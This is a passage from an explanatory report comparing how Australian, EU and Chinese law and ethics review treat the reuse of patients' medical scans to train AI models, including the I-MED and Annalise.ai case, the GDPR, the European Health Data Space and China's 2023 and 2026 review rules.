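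Under the Privacy Act 1988, information is personal if it is about someone who is identified or "reasonably identifiable". The OAIC considers the cost, difficulty and likelihood of identifying someone in the setting where the data are held. If identification is technically possible but so impractical that there is "almost no likelihood of it occurring", the information generally falls outside the Act. HIPAA's Expert Determination route is similar, but it requires a documented finding before the hospital shares the data.

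The OAIC listed the steps I-MED took. The table applies them to a record like that of the invented patient Ellen Marsh, using example values that are also invented.

| Step | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Separate the data from the main dataset | The shared copy sits apart from I-MED's own records |
| Run text recognition software | The software picks out words such as her name |
| Hash identifiers | Her name, address and patient number become meaningless strings of characters |
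| Shift dates | 9 October 2019 becomes a random date within a set number of years |
| Group unusual values | An age of 103 becomes "90 or over" |
| Redact text on images | A name printed on the scan or near its edge disappears |

Hashing usually turns the same input into the same string every time, so two scans of one patient can still carry a matching code. Data linked in this way are pseudonymised rather than anonymous. The link seems to have survived in the scans used to train an Annalise.ai model, which Buchlak, Tang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model on radiologist detection accuracy*. The scans came from an unnamed "private radiology group in Australia", very probably I-MED, where one of the researchers worked. The researchers could tell that the 215,332 scans came from 170,745 patients, and specialists checking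 the scans could look at the same patient's earlier and later ones.

Shifting the dates was an improvement on what Chicago gave Google, because someone who knows when Ellen Marsh had her scan can no longer find it by searching for that day. But if I-MED moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, the gaps between visits stayed the same, and Buchlak and colleagues describe one scan as taken seven days after another. None of the listed steps removes the face from a head scan, and software can rebuild a likeness from it.

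I-MED also relied on a contract that barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. The contract required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and to tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake.

Annalise.ai found and reported "a very small number" of failures in the de-identification of the data it received, and the companies deleted the material or de-identified it. The OAIC did not publish the number, which would include only the failures that somebody noticed. OAIC staff also looked at samples and found nothing identifiable, but the two companies had supplied the samples, and the report does not give their size. If the process had failed for 1 in 100,000 of 30 million studies, it would have left 300 studies identifiable, but a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 99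 per cent chance of containing none of them.

Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, accepted that some risk of re-identification remained but found that it was low enough and that sound governance was in place. She considered the errors relatively minor and closed the inquiries. The report calls the project "a case study of good privacy practice" but warns against reading it as an endorsement of I-MED's practices, which the commissioner could still investigate. I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025), issued the same day, quotes some of the praise but omits the warning.

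### What the National Statement requires

Australian ethics boards, called Human Research Ethics Committees, use the *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research*, which the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), a government research funder, issues with the Australian Research Council and Universities Australia. The current edition (NHMRC, 2025) took effect in June 2026. I-MED shared its scans under an earlier edition, so the current one shows only how a board would treat the project today.

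The statement gives boards more to consider than the US Common Rule does. Its definition of research risk includes harm to groups, communities and people who never took part, and the harm can come from the research's outcomes as well as its conduct. An Australian board could therefore ask whether a lung cancer model would miss more tumours in women than in men, a question that most American boards would think they had to ignore.

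It also avoids calling data "de-identified" because the term is ambiguous, and instead treats identifiability as a continuum that depends on who holds the data and what else they know. The Privacy Act has no middle category, so the OAIC had to decide whether the scans were personal information.

Even so, much research on records can skip review. An institution may exempt a lower-risk project if someone removes all personal identifiers before the researchers receive the data. The researchers must explicitly agree not to re-identify anyone, to take reasonable steps to stop others from doing so, and to share the data only in ways that add no risk of re-identification. Institutions can also exempt some surveys and observation of public behaviour, research exercises done only for training, and work on legally protected public sources such as registries of births and deaths. Institutions must keep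 a record of each exemption.

A project that uses personal information without consent cannot be exempt from ethics review. For medical research, only a full ethics board can waive consent, and it must consider more than privacy. There must be no known or likely reason people would have refused, and commercial use must not deprive them of any money they would be entitled to. The institution must also publish a summary of every project that receives a waiver, so patients can find out about it.

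Whether the statement binds a company depends mostly on who funds its research. Research that the statement's three sponsoring bodies fund, or that takes place under their auspices, "must" follow it. For everyone else, including industry, it sets "national standards for use", with no penalty attached. NHMRC has used funding to enforce ethics review since 1985 and still makes compliance a condition of its grants. A company financed by investors has no grant to lose, much like an American company outside the Common Rule.

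Privacy law can still require a company to get an ethics board's approval. If the company wants to use identifiable health information for research and cannot practicably ask for consent, the statement refers it to guidelines under section 95A of the Privacy Act, which require that approval. This requirement does not apply once the data stop being personal, so I-MED's de-identification removed the main legal reason to consult a board as well as the need to ask patients.

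### Which ethics boards saw the work

Neither the OAIC's report nor I-MED's statement mentions an ethics board, but the scientific papers about Annalise.ai's models show that several boards saw parts of the work.

The Bellberry committee, the University of Notre Dame Australia and a medical university in Ho Chi Minh City all approved the brain scan study. Buchlak and colleagues report that consent was waived for the de-identified scans, nearly all of which they used to train the model. So at least one board considered whether patients needed to agree to this use, even though, by the OAIC's later reasoning, no personal information was involved.

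These approvals are hard to treat as permission for the original transfer because they appear to have come after it began. I-MED started sharing data in April 2020. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, date the Notre Dame approval to 21 September 2020, and the brain study cites the same approval number. Bellberry's approvals have 2021 numbers. The chest X-ray product entered the device register in the same month as the Notre Dame approval. The current National Statement does not support retrospective approval.

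Another board, at the Wesley Hospital in Brisbane, approved a trial of the finished chest model. In *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (2021), Jones, Danaher and colleagues had 11 radiologists use the model in their ordinary work for about six weeks at the end of 2020. The board waived patient consent because the risk was low. The model had been trained on 821,681 images of 284,649 patients from five data sources, one of which was the same radiology network. The approval covered the trial, which took place after this training.

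If I-MED shared close to 30 million studies, the brain scans would be less than 1 per cent of them. It seems unlikely that I-MED or Annalise.ai holds an unpublished approval or exemption for the rest, because I-MED would have had good reason to mention it when the story broke.

A board reviewing the whole transfer might also have asked who would see the scans. For the brain model, 143 radiologists from Vietnam labelled the images and could see each patient's age, sex and radiology report. If they worked inside Annalise.ai's secure systems and under its control, as they may have, this would not necessarily have breached the contract's ban on disclosure. The OAIC's report does not discuss these radiologists.

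### Whether de-identification settled the matter

In *De-identified data AI*, the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth draws lessons from the case for other businesses that want to use de-identified data. On the firm's reading, I-MED did the privacy work properly and so did not need to ask anyone's permission.

There are good reasons for that view. The safeguards were better than Chicago's, and the software appears to help patients. In the Brisbane-approved trial, radiologists reported that the model led them to make significant changes to 92 of 2,972 reports. The model flagged two lung growths that the radiologists had missed and that turned out to be cancer. Annalise.ai funded the trial, however, and the radiologists themselves judged which changes were significant. Writing to millions of former patients would have been expensive and could have made the data less representative. A board would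 quite likely have waived consent for the whole archive, as happened with the brain scans, and under today's rules an institution might exempt the project from review altogether.

The consumer group CHOICE, in *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, takes the opposite view and accuses the OAIC of having "allowed businesses to surreptitiously harvest our data to their own ends". This is a little unfair to the businesses and the regulator, because I-MED had announced the venture publicly and the commissioner had few options once she found that the data were not personal.

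But CHOICE is right that the finding does not address the patients' main complaint, which is that a company used their scans to build a product it sells and nobody told them. The Privacy Act's test does not depend on whether patients would accept a use. With the same safeguards, I-MED's scans could have passed it even if an insurer had wanted to use them to build a model for pricing policies. The OAIC notes that I-MED followed the Five Safes, a framework for sharing data that includes asking whether a project is an appropriate use of the data. The OAIC does not report who at I-MED made that judgement, or how.

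The patients' anger is also relevant to whether a board should have granted a waiver, because it suggests that some of them would have refused consent. It is weak evidence, since people who learn from a news story that their scans were used may react worse than people who are asked politely beforehand.

So the first reading is convincing about individual consent for old scans, but much less so as a reason to have no outside review and tell patients nothing. Notices in 250 clinics would have cost little and would at least have reached new patients. I-MED has apparently since gone further and begun asking patients for permission, according to a June 2025 Crikey headline that a forum user shared in Domino's post *I-MED now asking to use patients' scans to train AI*.

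NHMRC is reviewing the National Statement's definition of human research and its exemption rules, and planned a public consultation for later in 2026. Changes to either could increase or reduce the amount of research on de-identified records that goes before an ethics board. These changes alone would not require a privately funded company to apply for ethics review.

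## The European Union: data protection law and permits for health data

In Australia, privacy law stopped applying to I-MED's scans once the company had removed enough detail from them. A European hospital that shares coded scans usually remains bound by data protection law, because it can still link the codes to its patients. That law applies whoever pays for a project and whether or not it counts as research. From 2029, a second EU law will let companies apply for permits to use health records, and hospitals will have to supply the records. Neither law requires an ethics board to review all research on records, and member states differ on when review is required.

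### How the GDPR treats old records

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data across the EU since 2018. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Before most new uses, the organisation has to compare the new purpose with the original one and consider factors such as how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect people.

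The GDPR makes reuse for scientific research easier by presuming that it is compatible with the original purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* for public consultation in April 2026. According to the draft, the presumption also covers a hospital that passes records to another organisation for that organisation's own research.

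Even for a compatible purpose, every use of personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, a task in the public interest or the organisation's "legitimate interest". The GDPR also bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. The research exception, in Article 9(2)(j), applies only if an EU or national law authorises the research and provides specific safeguards. Where no such law exists, the EDPB suggests asking people for explicit consent. Member states can add their own conditions for health and genetic data, so a project that is lawful in one country may need consent in another.

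Under the draft, a hospital also may not make treatment depend on agreeing to research that the treatment does not require. An admission form like the University of Chicago's, which covered both care and later research, would probably not count as valid consent in the EU.

Article 89 requires safeguards for all research that relies on these special rules. Researchers must use anonymous data if it is sufficient, pseudonymised data if it is not, and data with names only if they have to. The EDPB lists other possible safeguards, including secure data environments, confidentiality agreements and ethical oversight. Ethics review is therefore one option among several, unless national law requires it.

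A hospital that collected data from patients must tell them about a new use before it starts. A company that later receives the records must also tell them, unless informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. Patients can object to the use or ask for their data to be erased, but researchers with adequate safeguards can refuse to erase it if doing so would seriously damage the study.

### Whether building a product counts as research

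A company can do scientific research under the GDPR, whose recitals mention "technological development and demonstration" and "privately funded research". But research can be hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. The EDPB's draft uses six factors: a systematic method, adherence to ethical standards, results that others can verify, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. If one is missing, the company has to justify calling the project research.

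One of the board's examples is a hypothetical start-up that studies bias in generative AI. It works with a university, submits to ethics review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper, so its work qualifies even though it may use the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to improve its marketing does not qualify.

A start-up building a lung cancer model would fall between them. It would have a good case if it published its methods and results and let its scientists decide how to test the model, but it would struggle to meet the requirements on verification and independence if it kept everything secret and only released the software.

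This gives companies a different incentive than they have in the United States. An American developer can avoid the Common Rule by arguing that its work is not research. In the EU, a developer that made the same argument would lose the presumption of compatibility and other advantages, and the GDPR would still apply. An ethics board's approval helps to show that a project is research, so a company has a practical reason to seek it. The incentive disappears if the company can show that it holds no personal data.

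### EDPS v SRB and data that are personal for only one holder

The leading case on that question arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with others.

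The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person", according to the summary in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). If coding prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient, but they remain personal for the organisation that can reverse the code.

The SRB still lost on the main point. The Court held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation can identify them when it collects their data. It did not matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone later. The Court sent the case back to the lower court, which had ruled for the SRB.

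The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the case also matters for companies because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words.

Suppose a European hospital gives a start-up the pseudonymised version of Ellen Marsh's record, "Patient P-20931", and keeps the key. The record is personal data for the hospital, which must tell her who will receive it. It might not be personal data for the start-up if the start-up has no realistic way to identify her. It could be personal data for Google, which might be able to match the scan's date to her phone's location history. Under US law, by contrast, a record that passes Expert Determination is no longer protected health information, even for the hospital.

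If hospitals obey the ruling, it protects patients from the kind of secrecy that angered I-MED's customers. It protects them less from what the recipient then does with their records. A company that cannot identify any of the patients may have no duties to them under the GDPR, and the company itself is usually the first to judge whether it can identify them.

### When a trained model is anonymous

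A model trained on personal data might contain some of those data. The European Data Protection Board addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The board said that regulators must assess each model individually. It disagreed with some developers, who had argued that a model holds only numbers and so can never be personal data.

A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with evidence about how it selected and reduced the training data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted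 attacks.

A regulator would want evidence like the memorisation tests that Stibbe and colleagues ran on a model of hospital histories. But the opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so two regulators could read the same results differently. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) formed a team to speed up its separate guidelines on anonymisation.

The opinion also considers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the breach can make its later use unlawful too, and a regulator may order the developer to delete the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use. A developer that took records without a legal basis could therefore be fined for the training but still be allowed to sell the anonymous model. The board did not analyse the special rules on health data, which concern hospitals most.

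### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of the changes below is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the national governments had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). EU leaders had wanted agreement by the end of 2026, according to a draft of the governments' position, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

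The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected and the governments kept the existing wording. But the governments brought back part of the idea in a new article on pseudonymisation. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, explains that coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can. A contractor working on another organisation's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. This is close to the Court's reasoning in the SRB case, but companies could rely on it more confidently if it were in the regulation.

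In April 2026 the governments opposed an article that would let developers cite legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI on personal data, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as finished. The October text still includes such an article, now numbered 88bis. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, though its use for training is legally disputed.

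noyb's *AI* (2026), from the privacy campaign group led by Max Schrems, calls the article a "digital expropriation" that would let AI companies use almost any personal data without consent. KIberblick reads it more narrowly: companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and people could still object. The text may well make that balancing easier to win, so noyb's worry is reasonable for old chats and social media posts. It is much less convincing for medical records. Under the October text, health data could be in a training set only incidentally, as a residue that the developer did not set out to collect. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, stop them from appearing in the model's outputs or reaching others. A company that asks a hospital for ten years of scans is collecting health data on purpose,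 so it could not use this exception.

The package would also define scientific research in the GDPR. The Commission's definition includes work that supports innovation and may have commercial aims. A note from the Council of the EU shows that the governments' negotiators moved the definition closer to the regulators' six factors. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe welcomes the progress but argues that methods, rather than expected use, should decide what counts as research.

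Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether AI development counts as scientific research. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, reports that some amendments would confirm that training and testing AI systems can be research, while others, from the far left and far right, would exclude AI development. Of the two members leading the work, one has proposed a broad definition based on international standards for research and development, and the other would limit research to independent work in the public interest. The narrower definition could leave a privately funded medical start-up outside the research rules. Excluding AI development would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's new health data law, which treats training an algorithm as a form of scientific research.

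### Permits under the European Health Data Space

That law is Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space. It entered into force in March 2025, but its main rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. They extend to genomic data, clinical trial data and some other categories in March 2031.

Each member state must have at least one health data access body to decide on applications to use health data. Universities, companies and public authorities can all apply. Hospitals, insurers, disease registries and others that hold health data must describe their datasets in a public catalogue and supply the data when the body grants a permit. Individual researchers and very small businesses do not have to supply data unless national law requires it. In the Chicago and London deals, by contrast, the hospital chose its partner and negotiated the terms.

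The regulation lists the purposes for which the body may grant a permit, including health policy, official statistics, teaching, improving care and scientific research related to health. Research expressly includes developing products and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", as long as the work aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.

It also bans using the data to make decisions that harm a person or a group, to set insurance premiums or refuse loans, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. Activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law are banned too. An access body would therefore have to turn down an insurer that wanted scans to price its policies, a use that Australia's privacy test would not have prevented.

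#### An application for the chest scans

Suppose the hospital with ten years of chest scans is in an EU country, and in 2029 a start-up wants to use the scans to build its lung cancer model.

| Part of the application | What the start-up might write | What the access body checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train and test software that finds lung cancer | Whether the purpose is permitted and could benefit patients or staff |
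| Records | Chest scans, radiologists' reports and later cancer diagnoses | Whether the model needs all of them |
| Form | Pseudonymised, to link scans of the same patient | Why anonymous data would not be enough |
| Team | Two radiologists and four engineers | Whether they have suitable expertise |
| Protection | A legal basis under the GDPR and measures against misuse | Whether both are adequate |
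| Ethics | A committee's approval, if the country requires one | Whether the application satisfies national law |

If the start-up asked for every patient's full medical history in case some of it proved useful, the body should narrow the request. Before the Royal Free transferred data to DeepMind, nobody with the power to refuse seems to have narrowed the transfer in this way.

The body has three months to decide on a complete application, and the hospital then has up to three months to supply the data. Either period can be extended by three months, so a slow application could take a year or more. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension.

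Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason. Unlike England's national opt-out, the European one always covers pseudonymised records. It does not affect permits that the body has already granted. Member states can pass laws that override the opt-out for some important public purposes. These exceptions are mainly for public bodies, so a start-up working for itself could not normally use them.

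An opt-out is likely to remove far fewer people than a consent requirement. If 5.5 per cent of patients opted out, as in England, an archive of 100,000 patients would lose 5,500. The hospital in the earlier example, which wrote to everyone for consent, lost 24,000. The smaller loss could still distort the data if one group opted out much more often than others.

The start-up would never receive a copy of the scans. Its engineers would work in a secure data environment and could take out only data that are not personal. The model itself could be personal data if it had memorised patients' records, so the access body would probably have to apply something like the test in Opinion 28/2024 before letting the start-up take it out. Few access bodies will have staff who can run memorisation attacks, and the start-up would have an incentive to present its own tests favourably.

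The start-up must publish its results within 18 months of finishing the work. It may not try to identify anyone. If the model detected a probable tumour that a radiologist had missed, the start-up would have to tell the access body, which would inform the hospital. National law determines how the hospital contacts the patient.

### Denmark and Finland

The regulation lets member states decide in national law whether to require ethics review, and they may place an ethics committee inside the access body. Reuse of the same scans could therefore require ethics review in one country but not in another.

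Danish law does not normally require ethics approval for studies that use only registers or questionnaires. However, some research on genomes and diagnostic images needs a committee's approval if it could reveal important information about someone's health. Research on a model that searches old chest scans for cancer would very likely need this approval. A project that used only the same patients' diagnosis codes probably would not, but the researchers would still need a regional authority's permission to take information from patients' files without consent.

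Finland relies more on permits. A 2019 law created Findata, an authority that grants access to health and social records held by different organisations. The European scheme closely resembles it. Finnish law requires ethics review mainly for medical research that intervenes in people's lives or bodies, so a study of existing scans can receive a permit without review by an ethics committee.

However, the Finnish law was originally stricter about purpose. It let researchers use individual records but gave companies only aggregate statistics for product development. To use individual records, the start-up would have had to show that its lung model was scientific research. Under the European rules, developing a health product can qualify as part of the research purpose, so the new system could make commercial access easier in Finland, which pioneered the approach.

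Denmark's approach has a clear rationale, because an image can reveal something the patient does not know, but it addresses only that kind of risk. A large set of diagnosis codes can be easier to match to a person than a single scan, and it can be used to train a model that treats one group worse than others, yet it is less likely to need a committee's approval.

### Permits compared with board review

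For old records, a European permit should protect patients' privacy better than a typical American board does. The permit system covers companies without public funding and applies to pseudonymised data, which an American board may never review. After approval, the access body can still check what leaves the secure environment, revoke a permit, and bar rule-breaking users for up to five years. An American board usually has no such control after it approves a study plan, as the upload at Loma Linda showed.

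The permit system also addresses how users later apply the results, which boards are told to set aside under the Common Rule. It bans decisions that harm groups, including people outside the dataset. Because the ban is aimed at harmful decisions such as raising premiums, it would probably not cover a well-meant cancer model that works less well for women.

An ethics board is better placed to raise that problem before training starts, and to ask whether patients would accept a company profiting from their scans. An access body checks that the start-up does not request too much data, but it does not have to refuse a dataset because some groups are missing. The regulation requires publicly funded datasets to carry a quality label with information on how well they represent the population, so the start-up and the body would at least have a warning. Medical device law and the EU's AI Act govern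 whether the finished model is safe enough to sell.

An access body also has a possible conflict of interest, because its job is to make records available as well as to protect them. The board that admitted Foresight to its programme had a similar one. An independent committee could check the access body's judgement, though a committee that routinely waives consent would mostly add delay. For the chest scans, it would probably be most useful to require a permit for every project, plus a short ethics review for projects that train a model on the records of a whole population or a vulnerable group. The regulation allows member states to do this but does not require it.

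The regulation also lets hospitals and companies keep making their own agreements outside the permit system, so a start-up can avoid an access body's questions by approaching a hospital directly. The GDPR would apply to that agreement, but national law would again determine whether anyone outside the two organisations had to review it beforehand.

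## China: ethics review of algorithms

Under the European Health Data Space, each member state decides whether a project on health records needs ethics review. China requires review through national rules, which also cover some software that developers build without studying people. The 2023 medical research measures govern studies of people and their records. The science and technology measures, also from 2023, apply more widely and require ethics committees to consider what an algorithm may do once people use it. In 2026 the government added rules specifically for AI.

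### Old records under the medical research measures

The medical rules are the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research Involving Humans* (2023), which three other government bodies co-signed. People count as research participants if a study uses their health records, so Ellen Marsh would be a participant in the lung cancer project even though nobody contacts her. *Interpretation of the Measures for Ethical Review* (Wei and Xu, 2024) notes that the measures extended review to more kinds of institution and research.

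Universities, research institutes and all but the lowest grade of hospitals must set up an ethics board if they do such research. A board needs at least seven members, including some from outside the institution, and more than half of all members must support a decision. Each study must be registered in a national database before it starts. Academic journals must confirm that a board approved a study before they publish it, which gives researchers a practical reason to apply for approval.

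A study may be exempt from review if it uses anonymised data, or public data that the researchers obtained lawfully. Some work on stored samples and cell lines can also be exempt. But an exempt study must not harm anyone physically or involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests. China's Personal Information Protection Law treats health information as sensitive and counts data as anonymised only if nobody can restore the link to a person. The coded record "Patient P-20931" would not count as anonymised, because the hospital keeps the key.

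In China, a commercial interest rules out the exemption even if the scans are anonymous, whereas a US company that trains a model with investors' money can fall outside the Common Rule altogether. The Chinese measures do not define a commercial interest, so a hospital that trains a model for its own wards might say it has none, then later license the model to a company.

A hospital that supplies records to a company for research must also understand the whole project, put it through ethics review and keep reviewing it. A contract must specify how the company may use and handle the data, and the hospital must supervise what happens to the data when the research ends. The hospital would still have to consult a board if it de-identified the records first, which I-MED in Australia did not have to do.

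The measures' consent rules are harder to apply to existing records. They require participants' signed consent, or recorded oral consent from people who cannot sign, and let researchers seek consent afterwards only in some psychological studies. They include no general consent waiver for old records like those American and Australian boards can grant.

The Ministry of Science and Technology published an ethics guideline for research on AI medical imaging in August 2026. The guideline sets out when researchers may proceed without consent, according to Science and Technology Daily's *From Advocating Principles to Detailed Guidance* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that when consent is required, participants can withdraw at any time. Withdrawing may have little effect once a model has been trained on a participant's scan.

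### Review without a human subject

The science and technology measures name companies, unlike the medical measures, which name hospitals, universities and research institutes. Ten Chinese bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the science and technology measures in September 2023, and they took effect that December. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is a full translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

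It requires review of work that uses people's personal data, and of work that involves no people or animals directly but "may pose ethical risks and challenges" to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. If a company built software to steer arguments on social media and tested it only on invented users, an American ethics board would have no reason to review the project, because it would have no human subjects. In China the company would need a committee's approval because of what the finished software could do. Some American universities have begun to review research for its effects on society, but they do so by choice.

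Organisations in fields such as AI, medicine and the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if their research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the regulation does not define. An organisation without a suitable committee must commission another organisation's. The committee writes the method for assessing risk, advises researchers, reviews their plans, trains staff, handles complaints and reports to the government each year.

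For data and algorithms, the committee checks compliance with the law on data security and personal information. It must also consider whether the design and use of a model are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether the developer has adequate plans to protect users. It could therefore ask whether the lung model will miss more cancers in women than in men, a question most American boards would not ask.

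Committees normally have 30 days to decide. At least five members must attend, and two-thirds of those present must approve, so a project can pass with four votes. If the risk is minimal, two members can review the project without a meeting. The committee checks on approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop them. In an emergency, the review can be shortened to 72 hours, but the regulation forbids using an emergency to avoid review or lower its standards.

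### The seven listed activities and the outside experts

Certain projects also need a review by experts from outside the organisation. An appendix to the science and technology measures lists seven kinds. Four are biological or medical:

- creating new species that could significantly affect people or the environment
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and developing them in an animal's womb
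- basic research that alters the genes of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos
- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness

The remaining three concern software and machines. One covers systems that join people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, such as a headset that reads brain signals and adjusts the wearer's mood. Another covers algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes. The last covers highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks.

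The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. If it is, and the committee gives preliminary approval, the organisation applies to the provincial authorities or the relevant ministry. They convene a panel of at least five experts, including specialists in the field and in subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee cannot join the panel.

The panel checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking into account "the actual situation of China's S&T development". Two-thirds of its members must approve, normally within 30 days of the application. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion and generally checks the project at least every six months.

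*Interpretation and Implementation Reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review* (Zhou, Sun and Zhou, 2024) singles out the list and the expert panel as innovations. A panel would have been useful for Foresight, the English model that was added to a research programme with the approval of the programme's own board. But the list would probably not have covered Foresight, because the model estimated health risks for research and made no decisions about patients, and the list does not mention the size of a dataset or the sensitivity of its records.

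### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 AI rules

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments published draft rules on AI ethics, China's first, according to China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services (Trial Implementation)* (2025). The government has since adopted the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* dates the final text to 20 March 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry announced it on 3 April.

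The rules are in force but are still labelled "trial". They kept the main structure of the draft, though the title changed from "ethics management services" to "ethics review and services". Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* lists committees, service centres and expert panels in the draft, with the same intervals for later checks as the rules now in force.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the final text. An applicant must explain where the data came from, how the algorithm works, how the developer will test it and which groups it is for. The committee considers the model's benefits, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and protection of privacy. To assess fairness, the committee must look at how the developer selected the training data and tried to prevent bias.

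Geopolitechs writes that all companies developing AI must set up committees. The duty may be narrower, because the article it translates refers to the 2023 regulation, which requires committees only for sensitive research. A company without a committee can pay a service centre to review its project. The authorities can also ask a centre to do the expert review, but the same centre cannot do both reviews for one project.

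The 2026 list keeps the three categories of software from 2023 almost unchanged. Under an exception that comes with the list, an organisation may not need the expert panel if its system already goes through registration, filing or licensing under rules such as those on generative AI or recommendation algorithms, and those rules include ethical requirements. The industry ministry's science and technology department (2026), in *Strengthening AI Science and Technology Ethics Governance*, presents the exception as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

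China already requires many services that can influence public opinion to file their algorithms, so the exception could remove much of that category from expert review. Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense, but the protection would then depend on how seriously the officials who handle the filing take ethics.

### The chest scans under both systems

If the hospital with ten years of chest scans were in China, the ethics review requirements would depend on the form of the data, any commercial interest and what the model is used for, as the table shows.

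| Version of the project | Medical research measures | Science and technology measures and AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff train a model on anonymised scans, with no commercial interest | They can probably skip review | They must assess the risks and apply for review if the project falls within the rules |
| Hospital staff use coded scans | The board reviews it, perhaps through two members | Their committee considers the algorithm as well as the data |
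| A start-up receives anonymised scans and will sell the model | The hospital's board reviews the project and follows it | The start-up must also assess the model and apply to a committee if it poses ethical risks |
| The model clears healthy scans without a radiologist | The same review as for the scans it uses | An expert panel probably has to review it too |

In the anonymised, non-commercial version, the two sets of measures conflict. The medical measures let the hospital skip review, but the science and technology measures cover any work that may endanger health, as a model that misses tumours plainly could. Rules for a particular field take priority over the general rules if they fit the spirit of those rules. The hospital could therefore argue that its medical exemption takes priority, but a cautious committee could reasonably disagree.

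At least one university, the University of Science and Technology of China, tells staff to apply for ethics review if they will build data models from existing patient records. The instruction is in its *Scope and Steps of Ethics Review at the Project Application Stage*.

Whether the expert panel reviews the lung model depends on whether it counts as "highly autonomous", and the rules give no threshold for that. The project probably needs the panel's review if the model sends patients home by itself, but probably not if a radiologist reads every scan and the model only marks suspicious areas. The imaging guideline discourages letting the model send patients home by itself. People's Daily Online reports that doctors, not AI, must make the final diagnosis.

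The guideline also asks ethics reviewers to watch for a decline in a model's performance once it is in use, according to ScienceNet's *Ministry's Latest Release Regulates AI Medical Imaging Research* (2026). Guidance from the Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau in December 2024 had already included the supply and use of AI among the activities that need ethics review. Read literally, the Chongqing guidance could cover a hospital's routine use of a finished model, which American research rules leave to other regulators.

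### Independence and enforcement

The general rules rely heavily on organisations to report themselves. A project leader applies for review only if a risk assessment shows that the rules cover the project. The organisation's own committee writes the method for that assessment and decides whether the project needs outside experts. A start-up in a hurry has an incentive to conclude that its model poses no ethical risk, and the rules do not require anyone outside the company to check that conclusion before work begins.

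The medical measures forbid interference in a board's decisions and require members from outside the institution. But the institution appoints the chair, manages the board, assesses its quality and efficiency, and can replace its members. American boards are also often part of the institutions whose research they review, so this weakness is not unique to China. The expert panel is more independent of the developer, but the government departments that convene it may also want the industry to grow.

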